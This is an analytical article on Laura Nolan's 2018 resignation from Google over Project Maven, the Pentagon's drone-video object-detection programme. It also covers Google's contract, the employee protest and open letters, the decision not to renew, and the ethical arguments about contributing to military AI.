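# Laura Nolan's 2018 resignation from Google over Project Maven

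## Project Maven and Google's contract with the Pentagon

Laura Nolan was a senior software engineer at Google in Dublin, where she worked in site reliability, keeping large computer systems running. In June 2018 she resigned over the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used artificial intelligence to find objects in drone video.

The Pentagon started Maven because it had far more drone video than people to watch it. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, cites an estimate that American drones sent back 327,000 hours of video in 2011, about 37 years of viewing. The estimate for 2017 was roughly 700,000 hours from Central Command (the headquarters for the Middle East) alone. When Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, visited Baghdad in 2016 and asked who was analysing the video from the smaller drones, he was told that no one was.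 Where analysts did watch, the work was tedious and they still missed things. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who stared at drone feeds all day and could not keep up. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the defence analyst Gregory Allen (2017) described people counting cars by eye and typing the totals into a spreadsheet, while most of the footage disappeared unseen.

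Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel who later ran Maven day to day, had the idea of handing this work to software. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme, a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The resulting demonstration, which put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared, persuaded Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense. On 26 April 2017 Work signed the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), and gave the new team its first task, automating some of the video analysis for the campaign against ISIS.

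### From labelled footage to a box on the screen

Maven relied on object detection, which requires people to go through old footage and label the objects in each image, such as trucks and people, before any software runs. Cukor's team began with 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, published in July 2017. Allen put the first set of training data at more than 150,000 hand-labelled images, and the team hoped for a million by the end of January 2018.

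Engineers then train a neural network on those images. The network predicts what is in a picture and where, and the training program compares the prediction with the human label and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network can make usable predictions about footage that nobody has labelled.

In the field, the trained network ran on the computers that received the drone's video. It drew a box around each object it recognised and added a label, such as "vehicle" or "person". Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program, then located the object on a map, which analysts had previously done by hand. The analyst checked each label and corrected any mistakes, and these corrections helped to improve the software.

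A person identified each object, and others decided how to act on it. Sources familiar with the partly classified programme told the Center for Public Integrity that the algorithms helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets but did not select targets or order strikes. Cukor told a conference in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". The software still influenced the first step of the kill chain, the military's sequence from finding a target to striking it, because it affected which objects in view an analyst looked at.

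### How well it worked

Accounts of the first results differ widely. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who oversaw Maven, spoke to Government Executive in December 2017, shortly after the first deployment. According to that account, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time in the first days and about 80 percent just over a week later, after several updates.

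Manson's book is much less flattering. According to Kraus's summary, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. A Maven contractor later helped them get some use out of it, but more than half of its detections were wrong. The Modern War Institute's history is closer to Manson's account than to the general's. It puts early accuracy at around 50 percent, with many false detections and difficulty telling men, women and children apart.

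These numbers may contradict each other less than they seem to. A detector can find four out of five vehicles in view and still be wrong about most of the boxes it draws, if it also draws them around rocks and bushes. Neither Government Executive nor Kraus specifies which of these rates the figures measure. They also disagree about the location of the first trial, which Government Executive placed in the Middle East. The users' initial decision to switch the detector off is probably better evidence than any of the percentages.

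Part of the reason, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, was that the software assessed each frame of video separately. It found an object in one frame and lost it in the next, so the marks on the screen flickered. It also marked everything, which analysts found distracting. The tool earned some trust later when, during a live raid, it detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

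The early failures are a poor guide to Google's own work, though. According to an internal Google timeline obtained for The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Air Force analysts would not start as the primary testers of the company's technology until June 2018. Kraus writes that Google's algorithms went on to support Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019.

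### The contract

Cukor wanted Google from the start, particularly its research laboratories. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor tried both DeepMind and Google Brain without success. Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power, was looking for customers. Google won the contract in September 2017, after what Aileen Black of its defence sales team called a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights", in which Amazon also took part. The Intercept reported that the contract was for 18 months, which took it to March 2019.

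Google worked for the Pentagon through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Virginia, rather than contracting with it directly. This arrangement kept Google's name out of public view. Black told colleagues that neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent, and that the Defense Department would say nothing about Google without Google's approval. She expected the news to leak eventually and wondered whether the company should release it on its own terms. Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, was more nervous. In an email that Gizmodo reported and Quartz quoted, she suggested publicising the deal as ordinary cloud business while avoiding "at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI".

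Most Google staff outside the cloud division did not know about the contract until February 2018, five months after Google signed it, according to Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Gizmodo and The Intercept made it public on 6 March.

Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, then told a company meeting that the deal was "only" for $9 million, according to The Intercept, which cited the New York Times. Black's email of September 2017 had put the total at $25 million to $30 million, of which $15 million would go to Google over 18 months. On 8 June 2018 Greene admitted in an internal note, which Bloomberg News saw, that she had not always had accurate information and that the contract "actually was a different number". The passage Bloomberg quoted did not include the correct number. The $15 million figure is more reliable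 than Greene's $9 million because it comes from a member of the sales team writing to colleagues just after the deal was signed.

The third figure, $250 million a year, was a projection, and Google had no contract for it. Black wrote, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." The Intercept read this as revenue that Google expected to earn. It could equally be a forecast of what the Pentagon would spend on the whole programme, with only a share reaching Google, as with the initial deal. For scale, all of Maven cost about $70 million in 2017, and a month after the news of Google's role broke, the Pentagon added $100 million. On either reading, the sales team hoped for far more than $15 million.

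### Why a small contract mattered

Fifteen million dollars is very little to a company of Google's size. The deal was valuable for the business it might lead to, and Black told her colleagues so explicitly. She wrote that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's security certification and called that help "priceless".

The certification comes from FedRAMP, a federal scheme that sets security standards for cloud companies selling to the government. By March 2018 Google had approval at the "Moderate" level, which almost 80 percent of government cloud contracts require. Amazon and Microsoft had "High" approval, which, according to Bloomberg News, let them hold sensitive or classified data and sell to customers such as the CIA. Google therefore could not take on the most sensitive work, although Greene had put government contracts at the centre of her strategy.

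The largest contract on offer was for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a Pentagon cloud project worth up to about $10 billion over ten years. Black described Maven as "directly related" to a memo of 13 September 2017 about moving the Defense Department to the cloud. The memo was not among the leaked emails, but The Intercept reasonably inferred that it concerned JEDI, which the Pentagon had announced a day earlier. Bloomberg News reported separately that Google might struggle to win parts of JEDI without stronger security features. One of these was an air gap, which physically separates computers from other networks, and some Google engineers refused to build it.

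Greene later gave staff a milder version of the same explanation. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), she told a meeting that Google had pursued Maven at a time when it was actively seeking military work. This was a change for the company, which had actively limited such work in the past, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test*.

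### "Non-offensive uses only"

When the story broke, a Google spokesperson said that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". Google confirmed this to several outlets, including Fortune (Vanian, 2018, *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*). Its longer statement to Gizmodo, reproduced in Geographical Imaginations' *Google eyes*, described a pilot project that supplied open-source TensorFlow interfaces for recognising objects in unclassified data. TensorFlow is Google's free toolkit for building machine-learning programs. In June, Greene (2018) called the job "low-res object identification" in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* and wrote that "saving lives was the overarching intent".

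The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) reported that a Google team was building software to help analysts interpret drone images "to better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State".

The evidence supports Google's claim about human review. Every detailed account of the early software describes an analyst looking at the marked object, and the Center for Public Integrity's sources said outright that the algorithms ordered no strikes. But Google's mention of open-source tools made its role sound smaller than it was. The $15 million contract involved more than the use of TensorFlow, which anyone could download for free. The internal timeline records a meeting between Shanahan and 50 members of the Google team, a visit to a drone base to meet the analysts who would use the product, and continuing work on the user interface.

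The "non-offensive" claim is harder to assess, because the software draws the same box around a truck whether the military wants to avoid the truck or bomb it. Allen, who admired Maven, pointed out that drone footage can also help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked. Work had set up the team to support a war against ISIS. According to Manson in the interview with Bateman, Cukor wanted users to be able to click on a white dot to get a coordinate and target it, inside a "Google Earth for war" that he expected Google to build. Special operators asked Maven's staff for a similar dot that they could click to create a target ID. Greene conceded that Google could not control all downstream uses of its technology, which is in tension with a promise about what those uses would be.

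The Intercept wrote that analysts had already used Maven for drone strikes in late 2017, but Government Executive's account of that first deployment mentions only identifying objects in video from a small ScanEagle drone. None of these reports connects Google's software to a particular strike. Paul Scharre, a former Army ranger who studies autonomous weapons, said in an interview with Harshaw (2018), *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn’t Here Yet*, that most drone flights involve no strike. He added that much of what drones do instead is follow people and map terrorist networks. The term "non-offensive" fairly described what the software did on the screen, but it left out most of why the Pentagon was buying it.

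### Could it follow a person, or watch a building?

Gizmodo's first report in 2018 made a stronger claim, that Maven let the department "track individuals as they come and go from different locations". The evidence from the time supports a weaker one. Shanahan described an algorithm that boxed an object and then tracked it, and Google's timeline lists "(limited) tracking of certain classes of objects". But according to the Modern War Institute's history, special operators asked for the ability to track an object, which the first version could not give them. These descriptions suggest software that could follow a box marked "person" while it stayed in view, but not recognise the same person at another house the next day. The military still needed an analyst for that. In Allen's example, an analyst could rewind the video after a roadside bomb to see who had planted it and where they had come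 from.

The claim about buildings comes from emails that Gizmodo obtained in June 2018. According to Quartz's summary, Google had pitched a "Google-earth-like" tool that would let users click on a building to "see everything associated with it", and monitor vehicles, people and crowds across an entire city in near-real time. This matches what the Pentagon wanted, as Shanahan had already said that Maven's algorithms would go on to Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras on a Reaper drone that can view whole towns. Google does not seem to have delivered the product it pitched. Manson told Bateman that once Google chose not to renew the contract, Cukor knew the company would not build his map, and he took the idea to Palantir, a data-analysis firm, which eventually built it.

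Google's employees were arguing in 2018 about a modest tool and a much larger plan they knew little about. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's team had been trying from the beginning to put AI on drones themselves, and perhaps on missiles, and that the campaigners' concerns about this were "well-founded".

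## Why Laura Nolan resigned

Nolan found out about Maven before most of her colleagues, because Google wanted her team to help run it. In late 2017 she was the technical lead of a team that looked after part of Google's cloud infrastructure. On a trip to San Francisco she met one-to-one with another technical lead, who told her that a very big project was coming and that her team would have to be involved. She called the meeting "a pivotal half hour in my life" in her fullest account of these events, an interview with Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022).

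The project was to build air-gapped data centres, which would let Google process classified information. Nolan asked why the company wanted anything so complex and expensive. Her colleague answered that it was for Project Maven.

### What Google asked her to build

Commercial cloud companies usually store many customers' data on the same machines and use software to keep it separate. An air gap gives one customer separate, disconnected hardware, so an intruder on the internet has no direct route in. Michael Carter of the cybersecurity firm Coalfire told Bloomberg News that national security agencies also like to know which rack of machines holds their data, so they can wipe it. Jim Reavis, who runs an industry group called the Cloud Security Alliance, said that an air gap gave customers "psychological" comfort but questioned whether it was useful security.

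Google needed the air gap to move Maven onto its own cloud. In *Laura*, a first-person profile for Stop Killer Robots, the coalition she later joined, Nolan writes that the aim was a higher security certification for Google's cloud platform, which would let the company run Maven in-house instead of on the Pentagon's machines. Without her team's work, Maven could still exist, but Google could not host the classified part of it.

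Managers asked Nolan to help develop a system for keeping Pentagon data classified on Google's computers, according to the Sunday Business Post's *Google's Dublin workers asked to work on US drone warfare project*. Nobody asked her to write the software that analysed the video. Some press reports are less clear about her role. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence* says she resigned when she discovered that "the project she was working on" was for the US military, which suggests she had been building Maven without knowing it. The Sunday Business Post's report is closer to her own version. By her account, she learned what the data centres were for in the same conversation in which she first heard of them. She may never have done any of the work, since she writes that her immediate reaction was that she could not take part, "no matter how indirectly".

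### From the meeting to her departure

Nolan could not talk about Maven to anyone outside Google, and the colleagues she told did not believe her. They said Google surely would not analyse drone video to help the United States kill people more efficiently.

The meeting more likely took place in 2017 than in early 2018. Nolan gives 2017 in both of her first-person accounts, although the Irish Times' *Rise of the killer robots* puts her discovery in early 2018. Her colleagues' disbelief also supports the earlier date, because by February 2018 Google employees were arguing about the contract on internal message boards, and her colleagues would have had less reason to think she was mistaken.

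Nolan took her objections to "pretty much every senior person" she could reach. Many senior executives supported the project, and the company's leaders mostly presented it as support for American troops. Nolan did not consider the leaders neutral, because they received much of their pay in Google stock. She thought their real aim was to win JEDI, the far larger Pentagon cloud contract. She also signed the open letter calling on Google to cancel Maven and campaigned against the project inside the company, according to *Laura Nolan*, a biography from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC).

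On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract. On 7 June the company published its AI Principles, which Nolan told the Internet Health Report were "the last straw". The principles allowed such a broad range of surveillance projects that she concluded Google was still very willing to do this kind of work, and she thought she could speak about it more freely from outside the company.

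Her departure therefore seems to have come after the non-renewal, and probably after 7 June. The Irish Times reported that she had already decided to work elsewhere by the time Google agreed not to renew the contract. The two accounts are compatible if she decided in the spring and the Principles removed any remaining reason to stay. Either way, Google had already agreed to let the contract end, so she resigned because of what she thought the company would do next, not to force it out of the contract.

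This order of events also separates her from others who left over Maven. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reported protest resignations on 14 May, several weeks before Nolan left. No source identifies her as a member of the "Group of Nine", the cloud engineers who refused to build the air gap. Given her assignment, she could conceivably have been one of them, but the people who described the group to Bloomberg News declined to name its members.

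Sources differ on how long she had worked at Google. The introduction to the Mozilla interview gives nine years. USENIX's 2016 speaker biography, *Laura Nolan*, gives 2013 as the year she joined, which would make it about five. Corey Quinn also said "over five years" when he interviewed her in 2023 for his podcast *Screaming in the Cloud*. The shorter figure is more likely to be right, because USENIX published the biography while she still worked at Google.

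### Her reasons

Nolan regarded Maven as part of the kill chain. She writes for Stop Killer Robots that the software turned footage into data the military would use to identify and select targets, and that it looked for people and vehicles, including civilian vehicles, rather than unmistakably military objects such as tanks. The distinction matters because an analyst can learn much less about whether a target is lawful from a correct "person" label than from a correct "tank" label.

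She goes further when she says that she will not help to build "computer systems that select people to die", though Google's software in 2018 left that choice to people. In *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots*, Nolan answers those who find this human review reassuring by pointing to automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a computer's suggestion over other evidence. Her example is the Patriot missile system, where investigators of several friendly-fire incidents cited the operators' overconfidence in the machine. A box around a truck is a much weaker prompt than a missile system's warning of an incoming attack, so the comparison shows how Maven could go wrong but not how often it would. She also cites the US Army's use of Maven on Grey Eagle drones to detect threats autonomously by 2020, which supports her view of where the programme was heading but happened after Google's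 contract had ended.

Nolan's objection to surveillance did not depend on its use in drone strikes. She told the Internet Health Report that Google was helping the Pentagon to track every individual in an area in close to real time, and that a user would be able to click on a house and see a timeline of the inhabitants' dealings with other people. She later told Quinn that the tool might also show whom those people were connected to in a social network. Her description closely matches the clickable map that Google pitched but does not seem to have delivered, so her use of the present tense ("It knows which buildings you go to") makes a plan sound like a finished product.

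She was most troubled by the prospect of such surveillance in places where there was no active war. She cited *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 report on life in a part of Pakistan under American drone surveillance. It describes people who were afraid to send their children to school and, when drones were overhead, to go to funerals and other gatherings. The report is strong evidence that drones harm ordinary life, but it is less clear about the effects of surveillance alone, because the drones also fired missiles, which people may have feared much more than the cameras. The report also predates Maven by five years, so the fear did not depend on automated analysis. Nolan's point must be that software would let the military watch many more places in this way, which is plausible, since the military started Maven because it had too few analysts.

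Finally, she complained that Google had not told its staff. She told The Irish Times that she was "completely taken aback" because she still thought of Google as a company that organised information and helped people find things out. She also believed it had said publicly that it would stay out of military work. She later made a similar point to Fortune about a newer Pentagon deal, saying that people who build general-purpose technology do not necessarily expect to find themselves working for a defence contractor (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

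Secrecy about Maven would be a fair grievance even if the project were harmless. It is more serious if the work is wrong, because engineers cannot refuse to help with a project they do not know about. Nolan said that developers can easily work on one piece of a system without knowing much about the whole. She knew what the data centres were for only because a colleague answered her question.

### Was she contributing to Maven?

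Nolan's job was several steps away from any drone, so her case for leaving rests on the claim that working for an organisation that does something unacceptable means contributing to it. She told the Internet Health Report that she could not stop a large corporation from doing what it wanted, but that she had the power to "walk away and not contribute to it".

Taken literally, the claim covers everyone at Google. The company stores data for its own products and its cloud customers on a shared system called Colossus. If a military customer's files are on Colossus, an engineer who makes the system a little faster helps that customer, along with every hospital, school and Gmail user whose data is stored there. Accountants and recruiters also help by keeping the company running.

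Some employees accept an even wider version, in which an engineer can contribute through the company's reputation without touching any system that the customer uses. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, Breese (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind research engineer who worked on using AI to reduce the energy consumed by the national grid. Liguori came to call this work "building the nice face of the devil", because she and her colleagues talked about their good works without mentioning Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud contract with Israel.

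A claim this broad gives almost no guidance. Shareholders and people who click on Google's ads also help fund the company, but few would say they share the blame for Maven in any serious sense. An engineer on Colossus could also reasonably answer that nearly all of her work does good, and that her resignation would take as much from the hospital as from the Pentagon.

A more defensible version makes responsibility a matter of degree. It grows when the work is specific to the harmful project, when the project needs it, and when the person doing it knows what it is for. Nolan's position was much worse than the storage engineer's on all three counts. Google would have built Colossus without any Pentagon work, but it wanted the air-gapped data centres to take on classified work. Nolan knew that Maven could not move fully onto Google's cloud without them.

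Her part was still less direct than that of the people who trained the software to detect people and vehicles. Financial firms also buy air-gapped systems, and the Pentagon could keep running Maven on its own computers. Her work would have helped Google expand its military business, which is a real contribution but a smaller one than building the detector.

This version also fits her own conduct better. Nolan stayed at Google for about half a year after the meeting and spent the time objecting, which would be hard to defend if every day of working there were wrong. She encourages developers to question what their companies are doing and calls walking away "a perfectly reasonable thing to do", but she does not tell them that they must resign.

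### If others could do the work

Google hardly depended on Nolan. Bloomberg News judged that the air gap was not very difficult technically and that the company could easily find other engineers to build it. A Maven protest organiser, using the pseudonym Kim, told the writer Ben Tarnoff that protesters often heard the same argument about Google as a whole: "If we don't build it, someone else will." Later events largely support this argument, since Palantir eventually built the map that Maven's leaders had wanted from Google.

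Nolan concedes that she had little power to stop the project, but argues that if it is wrong to help build something, a colleague's willingness to do it instead does not make it right. Her argument is sound, but it protects only her own conscience. It does not help a person in Pakistan, who would be affected the same way whichever engineer set up the servers.

Nolan also answered that she could "go outside and speak about it", and she was much harder to replace in that role. Google could hire another reliability engineer, but that engineer would probably not have explained to journalists and diplomats what the company had been planning. Kim gave Tarnoff another answer, that workers who refuse at one company encourage workers elsewhere to do the same. This argument is about groups, so it gives little support to an individual who leaves quietly. It supports Nolan's case because she left publicly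 and, also in 2018, founded TechWontBuildIt Dublin, an organisation for technology workers with similar concerns.

### Campaigning against autonomous weapons

After Nolan spoke to the New York Times for a feature about Maven, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots invited her to the United Nations to argue against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a specific human command. She has volunteered for the campaign since, and in 2019 she told Benson, in *A.I. experts say killer robots are the next 'weapons of mass destruction'*, that such weapons should become as taboo as chemical and biological ones. Her particular contribution is an argument about software reliability. Every variable in a program multiplies the number of states the program can be in, so testers can check only a small fraction of them, and bugs survive. War makes this worse because enemies try to deceive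 the software, tactics change, and nobody can stage a real war as a test. She told The Irish Times that building an autonomous weapon that targets effectively and without error was "an impossible development task", and compared it with the easier problem of self-driving cars, which engineers had not solved after a decade. Driverless taxis have since gone into service, which weakens the comparison, although other drivers do not usually try to deceive them. Human soldiers also make errors, and supporters of autonomous weapons argue that the weapons would kill fewer civilians. Nolan replied, in the interview with Quinn, that guided weapons already hit what they are aimed at and that autonomy does not make explosions smaller. Any gain would have to come from choosing targets better, which takes the kind of judgement she thinks computers are bad at. She favours a legal limit on the total force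 that autonomous weapons in a region can use, in case a single bug sets off all of them.

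## The employee protest and the decision not to renew

Other Google employees objected to Maven at about the same time as Nolan, and at first they had as little success. The protest organiser who goes by Kim told Tarnoff that dissent began around September 2017, as soon as Google signed the contract, and that at least a dozen teams knew about the project by January 2018. Staff from several parts of the company, including Google Brain and DeepMind, took their concerns to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, and to the official complaint channels. Kim said the human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed the concerns.

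### The Group of Nine

Nine engineers in the cloud division went further and refused to build the air gap that Google needed for classified work. According to a Bloomberg News report carried by Gulf Times, Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard their objections and said the company would postpone the feature. One person told Bloomberg that the engineers had reduced the feature's scope. In June 2018 it was unclear whether Google had abandoned the air gap or planned to build it over their objections.

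Colleagues called them the "Group of Nine" and treated them as heroes. Bloomberg's account comes entirely from current and former employees who asked for anonymity. They described the refusal as a catalyst for the larger protests that followed. That is plausible, though people who admired the nine had some reason to credit them. Kim's long history of the campaign does not mention the nine, but Kim may have been protecting them.

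### The open letter

Most of the company learned about Maven in late February 2018, from a post on Google's internal social network. A New York Times feature, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, attributes such a post to the engineer Liz Fong-Jones, citing workers who saw it. Kim describes the post as the work of a group. Fong-Jones worked in site reliability, like Nolan, and wanted arguments about Google's products to stay inside the company. Kowitt (2019) reports in *Inside Google's Civil War* that Fong-Jones thought leaks about products gave managers a good excuse to tell their staff less.

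Greene replied that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Many employees challenged her in the comments, and the people behind the post helped to write an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Meredith Whittaker, who led the company's Open Research group, was among the campaign's organisers. The text, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduces, ends with two demands:

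1. Google should cancel Maven immediately.
2. Google should write, publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

The signatories replied that Greene's assurance ruled out only a few direct uses, and that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with the rest. They also argued that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent. They called the product a "customized AI surveillance engine", which was a more accurate description than Google's references to open-source tools.

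The letter collected about a hundred signatures on its first night and a thousand within a day, according to Kim. Google held its weekly all-hands meeting on the second day. A woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work asked what voice employees had beyond the question session. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, answered that being able to ask was itself a voice, and that few companies would offer it. Kim thought the reply "really paid us dividends". Another five or six hundred people signed that day and a thousand more the next.

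If those figures are right, about half of the signatures arrived within three days. By early April, when someone leaked the letter to The New York Times, it had more than 3,100. The count was close to 4,000 in mid-May, and on 1 June a person familiar with the deal told Reuters it was more than 4,600, in a story Firstpost ran as *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018). Kowitt puts the eventual total at nearly 5,000. Bloomberg News calculated that 4,000 signatures were roughly 5 percent of Google's full-time staff, so even the highest total would be only about 6 percent. These percentages are weak evidence of what the other 94 percent thought, since an employee could dislike the contract and still not want to sign a petition against the chief executive.

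### Town halls, resignations and academics

Google's managers responded mainly by holding three two-hour meetings, one each for the American, European and Asian offices, all open to everyone in the company. Kim recalled a woman with thirteen years at Google telling the leaders that she no longer trusted them. The leaders said that ethics was hard, that they were drafting principles, and that they could not put the business on hold in the meantime. Greene went a little further at a town hall that spring, saying she was sorry that Google had signed the contract without such principles and promising to take on no similar work until they existed, according to sources quoted by the trade publication Defense One and cited in Fortune (2018).

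The same Defense One article did Google a lot of harm internally. A senior defence official told the publication that Maven was a "pathfinder" that could lead to more Pentagon work for Google, whereas Kim says the leaders had presented it as a one-off. Organisers made sure someone asked about Maven at every all-hands meeting. They also circulated so many mocking memes that, according to Kim, managers began using them to gauge discontent. More than 700 employees joined an internal online group called Maven Conscientious Objectors.

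On 14 May news broke that about a dozen employees were resigning. Gizmodo (2018), which spoke to several of them, called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some objected to the use of AI in drone warfare. Others were angrier about how the company had treated their objections, or about unrelated matters such as its sponsorship of a conservative political conference. One said they could no longer recommend Google as a place to work, and asked, "then why am I still here?" Reuters later counted at least 13 departures. A few accounts mention "dozens", but the reporters who spoke to people involved found fewer.

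Academics joined the protest on the same day. Three scholars of technology and society, Peter Asaro, Lilly Irani and Lucy Suchman, wrote ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. More than 90 researchers had signed it by 14 May, according to Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration*, and 1,179 had by 25 June. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks that Maven used, and Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google founder Larry Page at Stanford.

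The academics asked for more than the employees did, including a pledge to support a ban on autonomous weapons. They also made an argument that was not in the employees' letter. The United States sometimes attacked people because of a pattern of behaviour seen from the air, without knowing who they were, and the academics thought more accurate image analysis could not fix that. Even if a detector correctly identified the figures in a field as men, the military could still be wrong to treat them as militants. The academics also predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce or drop human review.

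### The announcement of 1 June

Greene told her division at a meeting on Friday 1 June 2018 that Google would let the contract lapse. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) quotes her as saying, "And there will be no follow-on to Maven." Three people told Gizmodo about the meeting. According to the passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), Greene explained that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now.

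Google declined to comment at the time, so the account of what Greene said comes from unnamed staff. The decision is better supported, because Kent Walker, a senior vice president, confirmed it in an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained.

News reports differ on when the contract ended. The Associated Press, in *Reports* (2018), gave the end of 2019. Greene gave March 2019, which is when an 18-month contract signed in September 2017 runs out. The later date probably comes from a misreading of Gizmodo's statement that the contract "expires in 2019".

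The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately, but the company kept working on Maven for about nine more months, half the contract's full length. Kim called for Google to cancel at once and admit a mistake, and Gizmodo's Kate Conger told PBS News Hour that she expected the protests to continue for this reason. Whittaker, however, wrote on Twitter that she was "incredibly happy about this decision".

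Google did not ban military work either. An email to the signatories that afternoon said Greene had promised not to pursue "similar" Pentagon contracts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). People who knew about the announcement told The Intercept (2018) that Google had not committed to giving up other military AI contracts. Both accounts can be true, since nobody had defined "similar". The AI Principles that followed a week later ruled out weapons but still allowed Google to sell to the military.

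### Which pressure worked

Google did not need to decide on renewal in June, because the contract had nine months left. Its early announcement suggests that it wanted to end the dispute, and *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) also says the company was hoping to head off a rebellion.

The signatures alone probably did not persuade Google. Most of them had arrived by early April, and in mid-May Gizmodo still judged that the pressure had done little to change the company's position. Pichai said later in 2018, "We don't run the company by referendum," and told the same audience that he had listened to the people actually building AI. A chief executive has an obvious reason to play down a successful revolt, but his account has some support. Google could not easily replace its top AI researchers, and Wakabayashi and Shane reported that many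 of them feared Maven was a first step towards advanced weapons. Jeff Dean, the company's head of AI, had also expressed reservations about autonomous weapons.

A dozen resignations were few for a workforce of about 80,000, so their effect must have come mostly through news coverage and the fear that more would follow. The Group of Nine won a concession on the air gap, not on the Maven contract. Their refusal to build the air gap may still have made renewal less attractive, because it set back Google's plan to run Maven on its own cloud.

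Bad publicity seems the most likely pressure to have been decisive. Greene's stated reason amounts to this, and the timing fits. In the last three weeks of May, reporters covered the resignations and the academics' letter, and on 31 May The Intercept published the emails about the $250 million forecast. According to one of Reuters' sources, some employees were also planning a public rally in San Francisco for July, during a Google conference. The press had a story largely because employees leaked documents and resigned, so the protest worked mainly by creating bad publicity.

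Maven was also easier to give up because the contract was small and Google stayed in the running for JEDI, a far larger cloud contract. BNN Bloomberg considered Google a long shot for JEDI even before the protests, and the dispute did hurt its chances. A senior defence official told Defense One in April that the ambivalence inside Google was "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner. Even so, the employees had not yet tested whether Google would give up military work it expected to be lucrative.

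### The case against leaving

Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York and majority owner of the company behind Bloomberg News, called the decision a defeat for national security and for the effort to limit civilian casualties. In an opinion piece that Newsday carried, he wrote that the military wanted the software in large part to avoid hitting civilians by accident. He argued that employees who feared that machines would one day make life-or-death decisions should have stayed on the project to influence it. He added that Google owed its existence partly to Pentagon research on the internet.

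The objectors had already spent the autumn and winter raising the matter internally without success, which weakens his argument for staying. In reply to the historical point, Kim said that technology with military origins need not stay in military use.

Paul Scharre, the former Army ranger, was "really disappointed" too. He told Harshaw that Maven was well within Google's new principles because it involved no weapons and had no direct tie to the use of force. That was a reasonable reading of what the Pentagon said in 2018, but it looks weaker now. The journalist Katrina Manson told Hendrix that although officials had publicly denied any connection with targeting, her reporting showed that targeting had been the intention.

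The gravest charge against the protest came after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Maven played no part in the strike. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if the effort to put AI on drone feeds "had not been delayed", and he blamed the resistance at Google.

The team member's claim is possible, but the evidence for it is thin. It requires both that Google's departure held Maven back and that better software could have prevented this particular mistake. Kraus's history gives limited support to the first condition. Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest, including at least eight in Afghanistan, and the Pentagon kept using Google's algorithms after the company left. Losing a contractor of Google's quality may still have slowed later improvements.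 In the strike itself, a detector could have warned the operators about people they had not seen, but it would have been little help if they saw the people and misjudged who they were.

A Google engineer who had opposed Maven made a more general complaint to Manson: "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Kraus answers that software can save lives by spotting civilians whom people miss. This is surely true of some strikes, but it does not show that fewer civilians die overall. If software makes targets quicker to find, commanders may order more strikes, including where civilians are at risk.

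### Maven after Google

After the contract ended, another company maintained Google's algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the Maven work. In an early 2019 email, Walker told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over the contract and use Google's ordinary cloud computing service for some of the work. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. The unnamed company may have been the one Apple bought, though neither The Intercept nor Kraus identifies it.

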